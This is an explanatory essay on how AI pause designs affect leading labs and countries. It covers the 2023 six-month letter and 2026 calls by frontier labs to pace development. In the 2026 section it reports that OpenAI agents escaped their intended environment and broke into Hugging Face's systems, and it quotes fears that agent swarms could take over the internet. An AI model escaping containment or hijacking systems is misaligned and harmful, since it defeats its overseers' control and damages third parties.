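# Who gains from an AI pause: effects on leading developers and leading states

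## What a pause freezes, and how gains and losses are counted

An AI pause is a rule or agreement under which AI developers stop or slow work on making their most capable models more capable. Proposals differ in whom they bind, how long they last and what they allow in the meantime. They usually aim to gain time for safety research, or for governments to build institutions that can supervise the technology. Any pause also affects competition, because it changes what the firms and countries that are ahead when it begins can do to keep their lead, and what the others can do to catch up.

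The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the few developers that build them. Their main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Training produces a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Most frontier firms keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which makes their models "closed". Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models, and later rules cannot undo the release of copies already downloaded.

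Followers learn a leader's methods from papers, staff who change jobs, products and copying, a process known as diffusion. One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States (distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff and the help Chinese researchers get from American models).

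### Who is ahead in December 2026

The leading developers are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. The three American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their ranking changes quickly. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. The index is a composite of many tests, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

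*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another composite of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows by a day for every day without a new release, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. Raschka counts only public models and notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

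Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found, on its own index, that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, reports that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, using an earlier Z.ai model.

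Epoch AI compared models by country, including closed Chinese models as well as open ones. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison covers models only up to December 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This is likely because public questions end up in training data. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far behind followers are.

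The United States' lead over China is much larger in compute than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A country can therefore be a few months behind in models but very far behind in compute, and a pause on models could leave the compute gap unchanged.

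What a pause freezes also depends on its date. On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had scored the new Chinese model at 55 on its headline index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the OpenAI and Google flagships at 53. A worldwide pause that day would have left a Chinese developer in second place on that index.

### Four designs

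People use the word "pause" for at least four different arrangements, and these have different effects on a lead.

In a common halt, every developer stops improving its models at whatever level they have reached. Barnett and Scher (2025) favour such a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Their "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until there is justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe.

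A capability ceiling limits how capable any model may be and leaves anyone below the limit free to reach it. The closest current proposal is Plan A from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, the United States and China would stop advancing AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040.

Pacing slows the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. A one-sided pause applies to some developers or countries while their rivals carry on.

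A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose two developers each normally gain one point a month on some scale. The leader is at 100 and the follower is at 94, so the follower is six months behind. The restriction lasts a year.

| Design | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 112 | 106 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| Common halt | 100 | 94 | Leader ahead by 6 |
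| Capability ceiling at 100 | 100 | 100 | None, from month 6 onwards |
| Pacing: leader at three-quarters speed, follower at full speed | 109 | 106 | Leader ahead by 3 |
| One-sided pause: only the leader stops | 100 | 106 | Follower ahead by 6 |

Under the common halt, the gap stays at six points but grows when measured in calendar time. The follower now stands where the leader stood 18 months ago, so a figure in months would make it appear to have fallen much further behind, even though no one advanced during the year.

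The gap closes under the ceiling as long as the limit holds the leader back. A ceiling at 112 would not affect either developer during the year.

The effect of pacing on the gap depends on who has to slow down. If only the leader slows to three-quarters speed, the six-point gap shrinks by a quarter of a point a month and closes in two years. If both slow to that speed, the gap stays at six points, but six points now take eight months to cover instead of six.

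If only the leader pauses, the follower overtakes it. The follower would end the year 18 points behind if it paused alone.

This arithmetic overstates how quickly the follower catches up, because it assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. Where much of that speed comes from diffusion, the follower slows as it gets closer because it has less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of the problem, has a follower that starts six months behind, gets about 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to reach a halted leader. With that catch-up time, the ceiling would bring the two level only at the end of the year, and the one-sided pause would end in a tie. But the 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% comes from fitting the model to it. In the same model,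 a follower with the same lag but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

### What a leader keeps and what it loses

A halt on development leaves most of a leading firm's business intact. The firm can still sell the models it has already deployed and collect revenue and data from their users. It also keeps its chips, which have other uses. Gan divides a lab's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and assumes that a lab at full speed puts half into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. On those assumptions, a halt would immediately free half of the lab's compute. If all of it went to customers, the lab could more than double its capacity to serve them.

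More chips will arrive during the halt unless the rule also covers construction. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the American share holds, American firms will lead by more chips at the end of a halt than at the start.

A rule that forbids only further training would let a leading firm release models it had already trained, one at a time, and appear to advance while its rivals stood still. Barnett and Scher's version covers deployment as well as development, so it would prevent this. It might also threaten revenue from frontier models already on sale, depending on whether "deployment" includes keeping an existing product running.

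A leader may also withhold technology it has already developed. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, notes that the telephone monopoly AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but held both back for fear of harming its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its patents, more than 7,800 of them, without royalties. Economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. As this case shows, a government can freeze or protect a leader's position and still require it to share what it knows.

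In a pause, the leader loses growth. Frontier firms order chips and data centres well in advance because they expect better models to bring in more money, and they must still pay for them if development halts. The chips can still serve customers, so the investment keeps some value, but it earns less than the firm planned. The firms that have spent most lose most, so by this measure Anthropic has much more to lose from a pause than MiniMax or Zhipu.

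The size of the loss also depends on the design of the pause, and a leading firm probably has reason to prefer a common halt to a ceiling. During a halt, the leader keeps the best product on the market, and rivals are not allowed to match it. Under a ceiling, rivals reach the leader's level one after another, and some of them release open weights that any company can run for the cost of the computing. Customers then have little reason to pay the leader extra.

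### Two baselines

Whether a party gains or loses from a pause depends on the baseline. One can compare the outcome with the party's position today or with the position it would have reached without a pause. The same rule can be a gain by one comparison and a loss by the other.

The earlier example, with the leader at 100 and the follower at 94, changes if AI systems have begun to speed up the leader's own research. Without a pause, the leader would then reach 124 in a year and the follower 106, so the gap would grow from six points to 18. If both paused, the gap would stay at six.

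The pause looks like entrenchment when compared with today's positions, because the follower was in second place and the law now forbids it to try for first. Entrenchment means making an existing lead last longer or harder to overturn than it would otherwise be. The same pause is levelling when compared with where the two were heading, because it stopped the follower from falling another 12 points behind. By that measure the leader has lost two-thirds of the lead it expected to have, though it has lost nothing compared with today.

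If the follower would instead have caught up within the year, a pause that applies to both keeps it in second place on either baseline, and the complaint that the pause entrenches the leader is sound.

The word "otherwise" in the definition means that the second baseline is the proper test of entrenchment. It is harder to apply because it depends on events that did not happen and so can't be observed. Today's positions can be measured, which may be why so much of the argument relies on them. In a related complaint about pacing in the United States, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the number of months by which Chinese models now trail matters less than what the gap would become if American firms slowed down.

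The evidence on whether leads are growing or shrinking is weak. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from six to ten months to four to seven. Raschka's figures for the gap at launch show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor in 2026, then 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

If progress is speeding up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall further behind in capability. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A follower that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished. If progress accelerates like this, halting both developers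 early would freeze a small gap, and halting them a year later would freeze a very large one. The scenario's numbers are assumed, and leads may not behave this way. But a follower that expects such acceleration has reason to want an early halt, even one that leaves it in second place.

### Why a firm might ask for a limit on itself

When regulators introduce a new limit, they often exempt those who already have what it restricts, a practice called grandfathering. When the European Union began to limit industrial carbon emissions in 2005, for example, governments gave most of the permits free to existing plants, largely in proportion to their past emissions. A common halt in AI grandfathers the leading developers if it leaves existing models in use, because firms that have already trained a frontier model may keep selling it and nobody else may build one. A ceiling does so only if it is below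 the leader's level and exempts the models already above it.

Grandfathering matters more in a market that is already difficult to enter. Barriers to entry are the costs and obstacles that a newcomer must overcome and that established firms have already dealt with or never faced. Corrigan identifies four areas where large technology companies can obstruct AI newcomers: computing resources, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach customers. He worries that the market is becoming less "contestable", meaning harder for new firms to enter and compete in. These commercial barriers exist without a pause, but a pause could add a legal one, as could a licensing system whose paperwork costs a small firm as much as a large one.

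An established firm may therefore welcome regulation, and may try to write it. When firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, it is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. The state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices.

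Stigler argued that governments agree to this because the firms that gain have more reason to organise than the customers who lose. The firms in an industry are few, and each stands to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they lobby and pay for campaigns. The cost is spread over a very large number of customers, each of whom loses too little to make it worth finding out what happened. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938 and had not allowed any new trunk airlines by the time he wrote.

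Stigler's theory fits some AI proposals better than others. It clearly fits a rule that would keep newcomers out while the leading labs carried on improving. It fits a common halt less well, because a halt takes from the leaders the growth on which they have staked their capital. Airlines in 1938 were not asking the Board to ground their own new aircraft. A leading lab's support for a limit therefore proves little about its motives until the terms are known. If Stigler is right, such a lab would probably prefer a halt that protects existing products to a ceiling that lets others catch up, and would want a say in choosing the regulator. His theory concerns who seeks regulation and who profits from it. A self-interested sponsor does not make a rule bad, because the danger it addresses may still be real.

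## The six-month pause letter of 2023

The best-known early proposal for an AI pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 and signed by more than 31,000 people. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released eight days earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

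The institute asked for a pause of at least six months. It also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody could promise that developers would have that confidence within six months.

Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and was not meant to stop other AI research or the use of products already on the market. It suggested judging whether a system was "more powerful" by the amount of computation used to train it.

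### Whom the threshold would have bound

The proposal in effect capped capabilities at GPT-4's level, since labs below that level could keep training until they reached it. In March 2023, only OpenAI had reached it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May in *Senate Hearing 118-037* that the company had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, so OpenAI had the model by mid-September 2022 at the latest.

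Google was probably the closest behind OpenAI. In May, Google (2023) released PaLM 2 and announced that a more ambitious model, Gemini, was still in training. Anthropic had released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, and Meta had shared its LLaMA models with researchers in February, but neither company had matched GPT-4.

Some signatories had AI projects of their own. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, Musk founded X.AI on 9 March, 13 days before the letter came out. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the venture. Emad Mostaque also signed, and his company, Stability AI, released open-weight language models in April. Both companies were far below the letter's ceiling, and a pause would have given them time to approach it. This gave the two men a commercial reason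 to sign, but the institute's staff wrote the letter, in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

A ceiling at GPT-4's level would have worked against OpenAI. The first rival models of similar ability came out in February and March 2024, so OpenAI's public lead was about 11 months. A ceiling from March to September 2023 could have cut that lead by up to six months, and extending it to a full year would have removed the lead. When critics asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. The release dates support this reply only for the minimum term of six months.

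How much the pause would have set OpenAI back depends on what it would otherwise have trained in those months. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", in May that it had no plans to start within six months, and in June that it was "nowhere close". If these statements were true, the pause would have ended before OpenAI wanted to do anything the pause prohibited. But the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI itself, and in February analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's sales figures that GPT-5's training had already begun.

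Google may have had more to lose in the short run. Its largest Gemini model later scored above GPT-4 on most of the tests that Google reported, so Google would probably have had to interrupt that model's training or settle for a smaller one. The ceiling favoured followers in general, but it might have stopped the nearest follower first. The ceiling would also have been hard to apply, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, and a regulator would have needed that figure from OpenAI to tell Google where to stop.

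During the pause, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 and adding features such as the plugins that connected it to the internet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, told the U.S. Senate hearing that he would rather pause deployment on the scale of 100 million users until there were good safety cases. That rule would have hurt OpenAI far more than a pause on training, because OpenAI had the most popular product.

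### Objections to the letter

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that the pause, if imposed by the United States government, would have no force abroad, so foreign governments and companies would continue to build large systems and gain the know-how and the jobs. Companies at home would struggle to plan hiring, research and products because they would not know whether the government would lift the pause after six months, extend it or replace it. This uncertainty would probably have hurt Google less than a start-up such as Anthropic, which needed investors' money for its next models.

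The commentary also questions whether any American agency had clear authority to order a pause, or could detect violations without a whistleblower, given that data and computing power are widely available. Detection would have been easier than this suggests, because few companies in 2023 had enough specialised chips to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, and a government could have listed them fairly easily. The scarcity of such companies also meant that the danger from foreign competitors was small over six months. The labs closest to OpenAI were American, so an American moratorium would have covered them. The foreign danger would have become serious if the pause had lasted for years.

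Open-source developers objected to the concentration of control over AI. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), writing for LAION, a group that builds open datasets and models, argued that technologies like GPT-4 were too powerful for "a select few" to control. They also argued that slowing down would push progress into secret corporate and state projects, where public researchers could no longer examine it. They wanted governments to fund an international computing centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and open-source models. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures for the idea.

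LAION's complaint fits best with the permanent rules that the institute wanted after the pause. Those rules, such as certification of AI systems and tracking of large pools of compute, could have burdened small developers long after the six months ended. The complaint fits the letter's ceiling poorly, because open developers were below it and could have used the time to catch up, and the proposed computing centre would have helped them.

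Altman, who headed a leading developer, objected to the pause. He told the Senate hearing that he disagreed with a "calendar-clock pause" and asked what the labs would do when the six months ended. He preferred an agency that would license models above a threshold of capability, and wanted startups, open-source projects and independent researchers below it to be exempt from the heaviest rules. Marcus warned at the same hearing that regulatory capture could keep out "the little players". Altman's exemption would partly address this concern, but a small company would lose it just as its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's. Unlike the six-month pause, a licensing system would also have no end date.

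### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about an AI pause between people who all thought AI was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised it the following month in *Pause For Thought* (2023) and found nobody willing to defend the letter's simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed it. Most people expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

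Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. She assumed that some countries would stay out and predicted that their governments would invest heavily to leap ahead. The researchers who cared least about safety would move to labs based in those countries, perhaps working remotely. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad, while legal ones would look for loopholes, such as building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. As the outsiders caught up, political pressure to end the pause would grow, and governments would find it hard to lift the restrictions gradually.

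Chips keep improving during a pause on training, so if the pause ends suddenly, labs can make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in steps. The debaters called this problem compute overhang. Belrose thought gradual progress was safer because researchers could study and correct each system before the next arrived. She also expected safety research to suffer during the pause, since researchers would have no models better than GPT-4 to work on.

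An overhang also affects competition, because the labs with the most chips when the pause ends can advance the most. Better hardware would have had only a modest effect over a six-month pause, since computing power per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years, or growing roughly 15% every six months. Buying additional chips would have added more, and large companies could buy the most.

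Belrose's argument is therefore mainly about long, one-sided pauses. The institute had asked for all key actors to take part, which would have met much of the objection, but it could not make an unwilling government join. Alexander answered that countries could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did, so the risk of stopping alone was no reason to avoid negotiations.

Another participant, Quintin Pope, worried mainly that AI would concentrate power in dictators or corporations. He opposed rules that would put AI in the hands of a few supposedly safer companies and said he would support rules that helped small labs catch up with big ones. The letter's ceiling would have helped small labs catch up somewhat, though its sponsors defended it on safety grounds and never presented it as a way to spread power.

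### The surgical pause

Some participants wanted to time a pause more carefully, a proposal Alexander called a "surgical pause". The leader keeps going until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stops and uses its lead for safety research. This timing gives researchers the most capable models to study. The pause ends shortly before the nearest rival catches up. In Alexander's example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West pauses for 1.9999 years and still builds it first.

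The leader gives up nearly all of its lead in such a pause, but it chooses when to do so and stays ahead. A single lab could do this without a treaty or a law. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had promised something similar, and that people disagreed about whether to believe them.

The plan assumes that the leader can recognise the last safe moment and knows the size of its lead. Alexander acknowledged both difficulties, and supporters advised caution about both. Measurements of the lead are poor. Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag ranged from four to 14 months, with an average of seven. A seven-month American pause would have ended with China ahead if the true lag was four months, and would have wasted half the available time if it was 14. Public releases can also mislead. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its products in February 2023 would have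 missed GPT-4, which had been finished for months.

The size of the lead also depends on who counts as a rival. Alexander's two-year lead is the West's lead over China, but a lab that pauses alone also has to worry about the next lab, which may be American and only weeks behind. In that case it would have only weeks for safety research. To use the full national lead, all the country's leading labs would have to stop together, either by agreement or by government order. Even then the pause might end early. Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the discussion, pointed out to Alexander that the United States might notice China catching up and resume at once.

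### The year after the letter

No pause followed. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, because competition was too intense. He said many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race. In November, Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

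By March 2024, two competitors had caught up with GPT-4:

| Developer | Best released model, March 2023 | Best released model, March 2024 | Level with the original GPT-4 by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes |
| Google | The model behind its Bard chatbot | Gemini Ultra | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Yes |
| Meta | LLaMA | Llama 2 | No |
| X.AI | None | Grok-1 | No |

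At the end of that month, Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' blind votes between pairs of models. OpenAI had lost a lead of about a year even though no pause had taken place.

This history cannot show what the letter would have done, because nobody followed it. The year is also an imperfect example of unrestricted competition. If Altman's statements were accurate, OpenAI did not train a successor to GPT-4 for at least eight months after releasing it, so for much of the year the leader acted roughly as it would have under the ceiling. OpenAI did keep improving GPT-4, and its rivals had other advantages, including Google's computing power and the knowledge that a model this good was possible. The narrower gap is therefore consistent with the claim that a ceiling helps followers, but does not prove it.

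The year gives firmer evidence about a halt by all labs, because it shows how quickly the followers were gaining without one. If every lab had stopped in March 2023, Google and Anthropic could not have caught up, and OpenAI would have kept the lead it was about to lose.

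## The leading labs' own call to slow down in 2026

The 2023 letter came from outside the leading labs, and Altman opposed its fixed six-month term. In 2026 the labs began to ask for a way to slow down. Anthropic asked in June, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. Critics replied that the leading labs wanted to preserve their lead.

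### Three requests in four months

The June call came in *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. The post discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

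Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would need a way to check that the others had stopped, which is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. A single lab could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would do little except change which lab was in the lead.

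On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories asked for preparations and took no position on slowing down immediately. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

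A security failure in July had made the subject more urgent. OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Pachocki later wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

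Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Two things had since changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he saw the Hugging Face incident as a warning to every lab. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

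Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety practices. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

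The heads of the other leading labs responded favourably. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, which agreed with Amodei and said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours. President Trump, however, rejected pacing as a gift to China and on 14 September called the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). His opposition was a serious setback for Amodei's second step, because some of the coordination in that step needs government support.

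### What the labs actually promised

Press reports often blurred the difference between asking for the option to slow down and agreeing to do it. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, which goes further than the post did. Her account of the July statement, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), was closer to its text and described a request for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

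| Proposal | What it asked for | What the labs undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| June post | Systems to verify a slowdown or pause | Anthropic would research them, and expected to join a pause if others near the frontier verifiably did |
| July statement | American support for building pacing tools | OpenAI hoped to contribute to the work |
| September, step 1 | Outside evaluators inside every frontier company | Anthropic and OpenAI would admit them |
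| September, step 2 | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | Nothing until others agreed |
| September, step 3 | Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing until governments agreed |

The firmest commitment was to admit evaluators, which does not in itself slow the development of any model. Anthropic's promise to join a pause depended on its rivals and on verification systems that did not yet exist. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had retreated from an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Anthropic attributed the change to a regulatory climate that had come to put national competitiveness ahead of precaution. It might abandon its promise to join a pause for similar reasons.

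### The charge of self-interest

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise any that get in its way. He writes that Anthropic is winning the AI race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Trent makes a similar complaint about the word "frontier", which he says "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat" (something that keeps competitors away from an established business).

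The June post raised the same suspicion. Quartz notes that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May, at a valuation of $965 billion, and had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in the week the post appeared. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai also examined the commercial considerations behind Anthropic's call.

Saving money is another possible commercial motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Each lab has to spend heavily because its rivals do. If they all slowed together, they could all spend less without losing their places. Customers might get worse products as a result, which is one reason competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully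 Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent an agreed pause.

A slowdown would protect the leaders, as the critics fear, only if rivals were gaining on them, the rule held those rivals back, and the leaders' existing products kept earning money.

The ranking of the three leading American companies changes so quickly that none could be sure of being first when a freeze began. Altman and Hassabis also supported pacing, although a freeze in September might have left their companies behind Anthropic. The July signatories included people from companies further back, such as Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines.

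This makes it unlikely that Anthropic was using the call to gain an advantage over its nearest competitors. It is more plausible that the three leaders shared an interest in holding back everyone else, but the evidence that followers are catching up is mixed, and their lag in months shows no steady trend.

Even so, support was strongest at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the July statement, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. This may be because Anthropic was the front-runner and its employees had the most to protect. Anthropic may also hire more people who worry about AI.

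The June post called for a pause by labs at or near the frontier. This would stop the leaders' closest rivals and preserve the ranking among the top labs, but firms further behind could keep improving, at least until they came close enough to the frontier to be covered. The July statement proposes no rule whose effects could be assessed.

Amodei's second step covers frontier companies in democratic countries, so as worded it would leave out small American start-ups and all Chinese developers. Exempting Chinese developers is hard to reconcile with his assurance that a coordinated strategy would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Suppose an American leader and a Chinese follower six points behind it each normally gain a point a month, and the danger begins 12 points above the leader's current level. To reach that level a year later than it otherwise would,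 the leader must slow to half speed. If the follower continues at full speed, it catches up after 12 months and reaches the dangerous level six months before the leader.

Slower diffusion would probably delay the follower, but the American lead would still shrink unless the third step succeeded or other measures held Chinese developers back.

Karpf's argument is stronger on the safety rules than on the pace. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would add little to Anthropic's costs but more to those of a rival starting from nothing. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators suggests that a company of its size can afford this. Smaller firms might struggle, though Amodei's first step applies only to frontier companies.

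Existing products would keep earning, because none of the three proposals would take a product off the market. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training and that progress "will still seem fast", so his plan would let the leaders keep releasing better models. Favaro and Clark expected major economic changes even if capabilities froze at their June level, because the wider economy was still early in adopting them. Mowshowitz thinks that labs that moved resources from capabilities to safety would probably sell more, since customers would have time to put existing models to use. Followers would also keep their sales, which are smaller than the leaders'.

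### What the leaders would give up

Slowing down would still hurt the leading labs financially. Investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion were paying mostly for profits it had not yet made. A halt would put much of that future profit in doubt and lower the return on chips already ordered. Pacing would cost less, because models would keep improving and the company would still have new ones to sell.

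Karpf interprets the planned listing differently, writing that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". A listing raises money, and AI companies spend much of their money on compute, so the plan is hard to reconcile with a wish to slow down alone. It is easier to reconcile with a wish for a slowdown that binds everyone, because a company that expects the race to continue until governments act needs capital to keep competing.

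Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. A lab might therefore sincerely want a common limit and still race until there was one. A lab that only wanted a reputation for caution would do the same, so the conditional promises of June and September are poor evidence of motive. A lab would give better evidence by accepting a disadvantage before its rivals did. OpenAI did this when it partially paused after the Hugging Face break-in, although it also had an immediate security problem to fix.

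### Why racing might concentrate power more

Supporters of pacing can argue that the race itself would concentrate power, because automated AI research could widen the first lab's lead.

The lab with the best model can use it to build the next one, often before anyone outside has access. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Rivals meanwhile work with weaker models, and if the better model produces a better successor, the leader starts the next round further ahead. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that competition rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk, and that recursive self-improvement could greatly accelerate this.

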